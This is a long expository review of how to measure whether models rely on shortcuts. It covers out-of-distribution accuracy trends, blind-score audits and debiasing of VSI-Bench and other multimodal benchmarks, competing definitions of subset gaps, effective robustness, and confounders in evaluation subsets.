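The second condition is the hardest to meet. In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift separately for each trained classifier, so that it opposed the signs of that classifier's nuisance weights. As they turned the shift towards a right angle to the weights, the falling trend gradually became a rising one. A change of hospital would not be tailored to each model. The satellite experiment is better evidence on this point, because its OOD test used an existing set of images from a later period.

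### Images on which better models do worse

Accuracy can also rise on a whole test set while falling on some of its images, if gains on the other images outweigh the losses. To find such images, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, tracked how often networks classified each image correctly as their overall accuracy improved during training. One picture labelled "Dalmatian" also contained a football. Only the more accurate networks recognised the ball, which led them away from the expected answer. In cases like this the label is ambiguous, and the better network has arguably not become worse.

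To avoid such cases, Kaplun and colleagues kept only the images in the CINIC-10 dataset that a CLIP model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, classified correctly. They then trained several small networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by how much accuracy on it dropped as the networks improved. The 100 images with the largest drops in each of the ten classes became a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. As a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The same happened with a second network design that was not used to select the images.

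Kaplun and colleagues picked the images in CIFAR-10-Neg for this behaviour, so the subset shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. Networks with pretraining did better on the subset as they improved on CIFAR-10. For CLIP, this is partly because Kaplun and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also had an advantage, since CINIC-10 includes ImageNet images that they may have trained on. However, pretraining also reduced the number of images with this behaviour in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and that result does not depend on the choice of subset.

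Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for much larger subsets. Their method, OODSelect, gives every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between standard and OOD accuracy as negative as possible for a subset of a chosen size. They found the subset with one group of models and tested it with another, so the result can't come from fitting the quirks of particular models.

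For Camelyon17, the researchers trained 944 models and used two hospitals as separate OOD tests. The correlation was positive on each full test, but it was −0.3 or lower on a subset of 35,000 images (27%) in one and 60,000 images (41%) in the other. On a set of chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images.

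Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty or wrong labels alone do not explain the negative correlation in these subsets. On the X-rays, the share of images with no abnormal finding was almost the same in the subset (39%) and the full set (38%), so the negative correlation is unlikely to arise merely because the better models report findings more often. Salaudeen and colleagues suspect shortcuts, but a negative correlation does not show which cue the models use, and a subset found this way still needs a test that varies a specific cue.

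### Large pretrained models

Pretraining often improves both scores without changing the relation between them. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, the networks moved up the same line as networks without pretraining. On camera-trap pictures, they followed a different line. Two CLIP models with no further training lay slightly above the CIFAR-10 line.

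More recent work still finds mostly positive relations. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under visual changes of gradually varying strength and found that larger models lost less accuracy. Within one family of models, however, size correlated negatively with OOD accuracy (−0.358) after adjusting for standard accuracy. The larger models did better because their standard accuracy was higher, and size brought no extra robustness. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the positive relation as so common that it removes the effect of standard accuracy before comparing OOD scores with one another.

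A rising line may mean that better models rely less on shortcuts, or that the OOD test contains the same shortcuts as the training data, as some question-answering datasets did. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show the line, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests for shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations shortcuts depend on.

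More training data does not necessarily remove the inverse patterns either. Teney and colleagues point out that more samples from a biased source contain the same bias. There is little direct evidence on current large models, because the studies that found falling trends used much smaller ones. For example, the text models in the OODSelect experiments ranged from BERT to GPT-2.

### From many models to one intervention

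A trend across models does not show what will happen when someone changes one of them. Suppose three networks of different sizes each receive some extra training:

| Network | Standard, before | OOD, before | Standard, after | OOD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 70 | 91 | 68 |
| Medium | 93 | 76 | 94 | 74 |
| Large | 96 | 82 | 97 | 80 |

Extra training lowered OOD accuracy by 2 points in every network, even though the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.92 across all six points. The correlation comes from differences in network size, so the scatter plot alone would wrongly suggest that extra training helps on both tests. An intervention can also improve both accuracies even when models with higher standard accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy, as the best methods on Camelyon17 suggest.

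A scatter plot is still useful as a baseline. Wenzel and colleagues fit a line that predicts OOD accuracy from standard accuracy, then measure each model's distance from it. In the example, the line rises by about 1.8 OOD points for each point of standard accuracy. Stopping the medium network before its extra training lowers standard accuracy by 1 point, so the predicted OOD loss is about 1.8 points. OOD accuracy actually rises by 2 points, which shows that early stopping does more than make the model generally weaker.

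Whether such a gain is meaningful depends on how widely models scatter around the trend line. On ImageNet-V2, they lie so close to the line that even a small departure is notable. On Camelyon17, models with the same standard accuracy can differ by 45 points, so a single retrained network could easily land above the line by chance. A convincing comparison on Camelyon17 would apply the intervention to several pretrained networks, with several seeds each, and measure the change within each network.

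## VSI-Bench: removing questions that can be answered without the video

On Camelyon17, models with higher standard accuracy often had lower OOD accuracy. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training a model on similar questions raised its score both on the full test and on a subset controlled for shortcuts. But its score on the full test rose almost as much when it was tested without the video. The subset helps show how much of the improvement depended on the video.

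VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Some require a number, such as how many chairs are in a room, and close answers earn partial credit. Others are multiple choice, such as picking the order in which four objects appear. A model's blind score is its score when it receives the question and any answer options but not the video, like the question-only scores in visual question answering.

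### Knowledge and answer patterns

Brown, Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of shortcut in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025, revised October 2026). First, a model may rely on facts learned in pretraining. Refrigerators have fairly standard heights, for example, so it can estimate the height of one it has never seen. Second, a model may have learned which answers are common. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, a related test that uses single images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them, and bookcases in none of their 42.

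Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, and training questions made from the same templates have much the same patterns. A model can therefore learn these patterns without being trained on the test questions.

The two kinds of shortcut can overlap. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, and a model could learn this typical size from pretraining or from similar questions. Ceiling light sizes are much harder to guess, averaging 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A simple statistical model that relied almost entirely on each object type's average size scored 61.4% on the size questions.

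### Training on the test set

A blind test measures only what a model can already answer without the video. To measure what a model could also learn from the answer patterns, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five random parts. They trained a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once, so every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it.

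This bias score is the probability that the model gives to the right option, or the partial credit for a numerical answer. Suppose the untrained model gives the right option a probability of 0.25 and the trained one gives it 0.70. The bias score is 0.70, and the learnable part is 0.45. Averaging over all questions gives these results:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
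| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMMU consists of college-level questions with images. Training on its text added almost nothing when measured by averaging probabilities, and 5.4 points when measured by counting right answers. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Correct answers without the image therefore seem to come mostly from pretrained knowledge.

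A comparison with MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image, shows why an ordinary blind test is not enough. The untrained model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

Several questions in VSI-Bench can concern the same room, so a model might also learn facts about a room from the training parts. Keeping all questions about a room in the same part lowered the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench gain is less stable, ranging from 13 to 18 points across reruns.

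### Fine-tuning with and without the video

Brown and colleagues then built VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. For each question type, they wrote filters that removed questions with predictable answers, such as an object size close to the average for its category. They did not use the language model's bias scores to choose which questions to keep.

They tested the subset with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. The gap here is

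gap = score with the video − blind score

A wider gap is the better sign, because it means that the video adds more to the model's score.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Full test: video | Full test: blind | Full test: gap | Subset: video | Subset: blind | Subset: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
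| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 | +17.4 | +11.7 | +5.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the score with the video by 20.4 points on the full test, but the blind score rose by 92% as much, so the gain alone doesn't show a large improvement in spatial reasoning. On the subset, the blind gain was 67% of the gain with the video. On the removed questions, fine-tuning raised the blind score by about 25 points and the score with the video by about 23, as estimated from the full-test and subset scores. Improvement on those questions is no evidence that the model got better at using the video.

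The blind gain only approximates how much the model relies on shortcuts when it has the video. The model may be able to answer some questions using either the video or a shortcut, and the gap then understates what it can learn from watching. The subset still contains shortcuts, since fine-tuning raised the blind score there by 11.7 points. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the subset, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns among the remaining answers.

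### Removing the same number of questions at random

Removing more than half of the questions can change the gap by chance. To test this, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The fine-tuned model's gap averaged 12.4 points in these trials, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its 16.7-point gap on the controlled subset is far outside the range expected by chance.

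This control does not account for the mix of question types. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2.3% of the easy ones, which more than doubled the share of easy direction questions. If the video helps more with some types than others, changing the mix can widen the gap by itself.

An automated version of the filtering repeatedly removes the questions with the highest bias scores, as estimated by the simpler statistical model, and recalculates the scores. The gap was 14.1 points when it removed the same share of every question type, and 14.5 or 14.7, depending on the random seed, when it removed as many of each type as the handwritten filters had. The changed mix of question types therefore probably explains only a small part of the wider gap.

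The gap between scores with and without the video widened substantially for only two of the seven models that Brown and colleagues compared, by 4.3 points for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video and by 6.8 for Cambrian-S, a specialised spatial model. For the other five, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. The first two had the highest blind scores on the full test, 44.7 and 46.9, so they had probably learned more of the patterns that the filters target. A model that has not learned these patterns has less of an advantage to lose. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Video lost about as much with the video as without it, 5.4 and 5.6 points, so its gap hardly changed. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the lower blind score as their main evidence and the wider gap as secondary.

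### Later models on the subset

Other researchers have since used VSI-Bench-Debiased to check their improvements. *SpatialDuet* (2026) combines the answers of two existing spatial models without retraining either. It scored 6.87 points above Cambrian-S on a held-out part of VSI-Bench, and 6.74 points above it on the questions from that part that remain after debiasing. So the gain does not depend on the questions that the filters removed.

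The drop in one model's score from the full test to the subset is weaker evidence. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), SenseNova-SI lost 5.9 points and Cambrian-S lost 8.0, which the paper presents as a sign that SenseNova-SI relies less on text. With 128 video frames instead of 32, the losses were 6.6 and 7.6, so the difference between the models shrank by about half. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) treats a drop of 6.3 points as evidence of real spatial understanding, but a drop of this size is little evidence about shortcuts either way, because LLaVA-Video lost 5.4 points before any fine-tuning on such questions.

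Blind scores are more informative. On MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from a few viewpoints, a model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them. SenseNova-SI had nearly the same blind score, 52.5%, but scored 85.6% with the images.

Newer general models still have plenty of room to improve on the subset. *ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.0% for GPT-5.5 and 48.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *VideoCoS* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are not directly comparable with the table above because they give each question type equal weight, whereas Brown and colleagues average over questions.

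### Filtering out whatever a model answers blind

Many benchmark designers use the blind test itself to filter questions. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar excluded questions that language models could answer without the image, and human reviewers then checked the rest. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, first removed questions that text-only models answered correctly.

MMMU-Pro still had shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the answer options alone chose correctly 51% of the time without seeing the question or image. Guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 answered 48% of a four-option version correctly without the images and 76% with them. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy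 without the images.

The wording of the prompt also affects the blind score. GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without saying so than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. When models weren't told, they often described an image that did not exist. A filter that prompts models to guess may therefore miss some questions they can answer blind.

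Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. Many of the removals must be due to lucky guesses, because with three models guessing independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models used in the filtering. Each of them answered all of these questions wrongly from the text, so a model that gives the same answer after seeing the image will be wrong again. The filtered set therefore resembles a conflicting subset more than a neutral one. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five answer options, accuracy fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks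 after filtering, but on MMMU-Pro the reversal depends on a difference of 1.1 points, or about five questions.

### When a stronger model comes along

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether such a filter, built with one model, also works for others, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times, seeing only the four answer options, in a random order each time. Ovcharov removed a question if the model chose the right option at least five times, which random guessing would do for 2.7% of questions. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, also seeing only the options.

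Many of the options are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law can often tell which one is true. In one example, the correct option says that a child may carry out "minor" everyday transactions, while a wrong one says "various". Although the exam was public, Ovcharov found little evidence that the models had memorised it. The models may be using real legal knowledge, but in that case the benchmark does not test whether they can apply it to the question.

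A model can also score above chance without the video by favoring one answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions because it answered "A" 92% of the time and "A" was correct slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone and subtracted it from the model's blind score, which left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6 and 0.5 for Llama.

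The examples in a prompt can also reveal the answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote questions and options from random words, so no option could be better than another. When they put the option marked correct in the same position in the worked examples and the test question, some models scored above 95%. Replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer brought several models close to chance.

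Multiple choice can hide differences between models even when the models are shown the question. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares small and large language models on medical questions and reports an average gap of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without.

### Rewriting questions and using more filters

Designers can rewrite questions instead of removing them, which keeps the benchmark at its original size. *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025) did this for NeXT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos. In a check with four volunteers, accuracy without the video fell from 79.3% to 44.6%, while accuracy with it fell only from 96.4% to 93.9%. This showed that the rewritten questions were still answerable with the video, which a drop in model scores alone could not have shown. Rewriting can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov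 rewrote the wrong options in the legal exam, blind accuracy fell to 16.8%, far enough below chance to show that the options again gave information about the answer.

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, a method that used no frames came within five points of a reference model that had the video, or beat it. This was more common among newer benchmarks (34% of those released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% of earlier ones). Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which many designers now use to write questions, leave patterns in the text.

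They also tested for shortcuts that a blind test cannot detect. On 51 benchmarks that had passed the earlier tests, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Many questions about events in a video therefore don't require a model to follow the order of those events.

Song and colleagues selected 840 of the hardest questions that remained after screening. Using software tools to inspect the videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% on these and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5%. Without the video, they scored 18.7% and 20.7%, so most of their success depended on the video. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 9.5% with the video and 1.4% without it. Its scores are low partly because Song and colleagues had used this model to screen the questions and had removed those it could answer from the text or a single frame.

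## How to define and interpret the gap between subset scores

Researchers have measured the subset gap in several ways. Prediction bias on SQuAD subtracts one cautious estimate from another, GQA-OOD divides the difference by accuracy on rare answers, and UrbanCars compares accuracy on conflicting pictures with standard accuracy. A gap can grow under one formula and shrink under another, even when both are applied to the same scores.

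### Four measures of one change

Suppose a model scores 90% on aligned examples and 60% on conflicting ones, and a new model improves both scores, to 95% and 64%. For each measure, the last column gives the score on conflicting examples that would have left the measure unchanged, with the new model's score on aligned examples held at 95%.

| Measure | Formula | Old model | New model | Conflicting score for no change |
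|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | aligned accuracy − conflicting accuracy | 30 points | 31 points | 65.0 |
| Relative drop | absolute gap / aligned accuracy | 33.3% | 32.6% | 63.3 |
| Error ratio | conflicting error rate / aligned error rate | 4.0 | 7.2 | 80.0 |
| Log-odds difference | log-odds of a right answer, aligned − conflicting | 1.79 | 2.37 | 76.0 |

The new model's 64% clears only the bar for the relative drop, so that gap narrows and the other three widen.

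The absolute gap is how many more errors the model makes per 100 examples when the shortcut points to the wrong answer than when it points to the right one. If the test set has only aligned and conflicting examples, the gap between standard accuracy and accuracy on the conflicting examples equals the absolute gap multiplied by the aligned share, so at 80% aligned the two models have gaps of 24.0 and 24.8 points. This gap would be larger on a test set with more aligned examples, even if the model's accuracy on each subset stayed the same.

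The relative drop is the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) prefers it for comparing models of different ability. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but their relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%. Neither measure accounts for guessing. With two equally common answers, chance accuracy is 50%, so the first model lost a sixth of its advantage over chance and the second lost half.

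The error ratio shows that the old model is four times as likely to err on a conflicting example as on an aligned one. The ratio becomes unstable when aligned errors are rare. Raising accuracy on aligned examples from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, even if accuracy on conflicting examples stays the same.

The log-odds difference compares the odds of a right answer on the two subsets. The old model's odds are 9 to 1 on aligned examples and 1.5 to 1 on conflicting ones. These differ by a factor of 6, so the log-odds difference is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. For the new model the factor is 10.7. Unlike the two ratios, this measure has the same size whether it is calculated from accuracy or from errors. It resembles the sum of evidence in the two-cue model, but it does not measure the weight that a model puts on the shortcut, because the odds describe a whole subset and not a single answer.

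### Why the measures disagree

Health researchers have the same problem when they compare groups of people. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of an exam passed by 80% of one group and 63% of another. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering the pass mark can raise these rates to about 95% and 87%. The absolute gap then falls from 17 points to 8, but the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, even though nobody's ability has changed. In US data, breast screening rates rose between 1990 and 1998 from 52.7% to 68.0% for white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% for Hispanic women. The ratio of screening rates fell from 1.17 to 1.13, while the ratio of non-screening rates rose from 1.16 to 1.24.

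Each measure in the table stretches the accuracy scale in some way and then subtracts one score from the other. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule from measurement theory that if one condition always scores higher than the other, some stretching of the scale can make two unequal differences equal. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates this with memory, where equal effects on memory strength can look unequal as percentages of words recalled. There is therefore no fact about whether the gap between 90 and 60 is smaller than the gap between 95 and 64, unless the question being asked determines which scale to use.

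All four measures agree when the two scores move towards each other. If the new model had scored 86% on the aligned subset and 72% on the conflicting subset, every measure would have shown a narrower gap, because lowering the aligned score and raising the conflicting score narrows the gap under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores.

Absolute and relative measures also disagree more often when the gap is large. *Measuring health disparities* considers random increases in the disease rates of two groups. Absolute and relative disparities move in the same direction 97% of the time if the rates start at 20% and 19%, but only half the time if they start at 20% and 0.1%. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews typically recommend presenting both measures, but that many studies still give only the relative one.

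Sometimes the choice of gap measure changes the size of a finding but not its direction. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark on which a search model has to find a version of a maths problem that a language model has reworded. One search model, trained on pairs made by the benchmark's own procedure, found 62.4% of the reworded versions, while another, trained on pairs checked by algebra software, found 17.1%. On real problems printed in two languages, the scores were 66.3% and 56.5%. The first model's lead was smaller on the real problems by about 79% when measured as an absolute gap, 80% in log-odds, and about 60% as the share of errors removed. All three measures support the claim that most of the lead was specific to the benchmark.

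### Levelling down

Suppose a third model scores 80% on aligned examples and 60% on conflicting ones. Compared with the original model, its absolute gap falls from 30 points to 20, its relative drop from 33.3% to 25%, its error ratio from 4 to 2 and its log-odds difference from 1.79 to 0.98. All four measures improve, even though the model is worse on aligned examples and no better on conflicting ones. This is called levelling down, and switching to another gap measure will not reveal it.

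*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how trying to make a model equally good for different groups of people can make it worse for some of them. In its hypothetical example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, they can narrow the gap only by relabeling some white patients as low-risk, which helps no one and makes the system miss more cancers among white patients.

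The incentive comes from asking for equality and accuracy together. Requiring two detection rates to be equal doesn't determine what the shared rate should be, and changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. One group's rate rose, the other's fell, and they met somewhere in the middle. They also point out that the usual practice of reporting only the difference between the rates hides the losses. They propose instead setting a minimum rate that every group must reach.

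Narrowing one gap may leave a smaller group worse off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that in 69.9% of cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, the gap between combined groups (such as Black women and white men) widened or accuracy for the worst combined group fell. Some of this would happen by chance, and one method accounts for nearly all of the excess over chance. Adjusting decision thresholds to equalise error rates lowered both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points.

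A fall in the aligned score is a trade-off rather than levelling down if the conflicting score rises. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two vision-language models on a growing variety of shortcuts narrowed the gap by raising their accuracy on examples with misleading cues and lowering it on examples without them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of example matters.

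### Effective robustness

A gap can also change simply because a model has become more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the example of two models whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and from 90% to 76% between a standard and a shifted test. The second is slightly better on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points and the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they measure each model's distance from a fitted line, as Wenzel and colleagues later did:

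effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

They fitted the line to 78 ImageNet models trained without any robustness method. The line is straight when accuracy is plotted as log-odds. Suppose it predicts that the odds of a correct answer on the shifted test are a third of the odds on the standard test. The first model's odds are then predicted to fall from 4 to 1.33, which is an accuracy of 57.1%, so its effective robustness is 17.9 points. The second model's odds are predicted to fall from 9 to 3, which is an accuracy of 75%, so its effective robustness is 1 point.

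An intervention that turned the second model into the first would raise effective robustness by 16.9 points but make the model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, which here is −1 point. They consider an intervention useful only if both figures are positive. The two figures conflicted for adversarial training. On a test of whether models stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points for ResNet-50 networks.

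Effective robustness also depends on which models define "ordinary" and which test set is treated as standard. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models lie well above the line for models trained on ImageNet. But that line uses ImageNet as the standard test, and the CLIP models were trained on other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC.

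Each group looked robust when the standard test came from a different source than its training data, because its low score on that test led to a low prediction for its accuracy on shifted images. Shi and colleagues removed this effect by predicting shifted accuracy from both standard tests. For CLIP models trained on another collection, LAION, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. These models may still be very accurate on shifted images, but no more than their scores on the two standard tests predict.

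The correction needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which is impossible to build when a company keeps that data private. A line may also be the wrong baseline. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no apparent linear trend across models trained on a wide range of datasets. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a shortcut in the data bends the relation between accuracies on two subpopulations into a crescent. So on a controlled subset, some of a model's distance from a straight line may reflect its position along the curve. It is worth plotting the baseline models before trusting that distance, because on Camelyon17 they hardly formed a line.

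### What else can produce a gap

Suppose a model ignores the background completely and scores 95% on sharp photographs and 70% on blurred ones. If 20% of the aligned photographs and 60% of the conflicting ones are blurred, it scores 90% on the aligned subset and 80% on the conflicting subset. The 10-point gap comes from blur rather than the shortcut, and it disappears if the researcher weights the photographs so that both subsets have the same share of blurred ones.

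This kind of matching works for any measured difference. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) extends it to many features at once. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment scored 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. A second classifier is trained to predict which state a person comes from, and people it cannot classify confidently get more weight because such people are common in both states. Any difference in score that remains among these comparable people comes from a changed relation between the inputs and employment. The rest of the drop comes from Maryland having more people who are hard to predict or unfamiliar to the model. To compare aligned and conflicting examples this way, a researcher would have to match on features that don't reveal which subset an example belongs to, or no comparable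 examples would be left.

Difficulty is hard to match because researchers can measure it only roughly. Models scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet test set, even though the two sets had been matched on the share of annotators who agreed that a picture fitted its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that this share came from only about ten annotators per picture. The new pictures came from a pool with many poor candidates, so a high share was more often due to luck. When 40 new annotators judged each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. The remedy is to measure difficulty again with new annotators after the matching.

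Human scores, as in the SQuAD study, are a more direct check, but they can miss differences that affect models. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people classify ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 about equally well. Difficulty scores from models, on the other hand, can partly reflect the shortcut itself. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, rated images by how uncertain a set of trained networks was about them, and found that the uncertain images caused most of the accuracy drop on three variants of CIFAR-10. But they think some of these images were confusing because the networks had learned to associate their backgrounds and colours with several classes. Matching subsets on such a score could therefore remove part of the shortcut's effect along with the difference in difficulty.

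Wrong labels also lower a score. With two classes, a model that gives the true answer 90% of the time will score 82% if a random tenth of the labels are wrong. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that scores on SQuAD and MultiNLI depend substantially on label noise as well as difficulty. Reviewers can check for this by examining the labels in both subsets without knowing which subset an example belongs to.

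Like the blur in the example, a different mix of classes in the two subsets can create a gap that the shortcut did not cause. One can check for this by calculating accuracy for each class and averaging the classes with the same weights in both subsets. This check is impossible on HANS because every aligned example is an entailment and every conflicting one is not. A model that generally tends to answer "entailment" would therefore show a gap even if word overlap had no influence on it. Separating the two explanations requires examples without the overlap cue.

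### Subsets that build in a gap

Researchers sometimes choose the subset in a way that guarantees low scores. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among better models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Swag, a commonsense test, was also filtered against existing models. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%.

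Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered test sets with 18 models. The ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model was used to filter, and filtering favoured examples whose labels annotators disagreed on. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores meaningless as measures of capability when the test examples were chosen because models fail on them. A researcher can avoid the problem by selecting examples with a rule about the shortcut, or at least by testing models that weren't used in the selection.

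Choosing a cut-off to maximise the gap, as in the SQuAD study, inflates the gap less. If two subsets of 400 examples each have the same true accuracy of about 80%, their scores will typically differ by around 3 points by chance. The largest difference across 20 independent splits will average about 5 points. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring cut-offs share most of their examples, but it doesn't disappear. The split should be fixed in advance, or chosen on one half of the data and the gap measured on the other. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies this principle to groups of patients or customers by having an expert decide beforehand how large a group and how large a drop would matter.

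Scores on small subsets need confidence intervals. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of how image resolution affects vision-language models, recommends at least 75 examples in each subset. Even with 75 examples, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, and narrowing that to 3 points takes about 1,000 examples. These intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test examples. The HANS scores of 100 BERT models differed by far more than that, so the interval should also reflect differences between training runs. Habibullah and colleagues resampled both the test questions and eight training runs, and their 9.7-point difference on real problems had an interval from 4.0 to 15.7.

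Random subsets of the same size, as used on VSI-Bench, also help rule out chance when a gap comes from removing examples. They can't rule out blur, bad labels or a different class mix, because a random subset has none of these problems.

### Why the gap alone does not identify the cue

A zero gap is good evidence that the model uses the core feature only if both scores are high and the researcher has ruled out other cues. A model that guesses between two answers scores 50% on both subsets and has no gap. A model that relies on another shortcut, such as a watermark, also has no gap if that shortcut works equally well in both subsets. The gap can also be zero because two effects cancel. If the birds are larger and easier to recognise in the pictures where the background conflicts with the bird, a model may lose 10 points there because of the background and gain 10 because of the easier birds.

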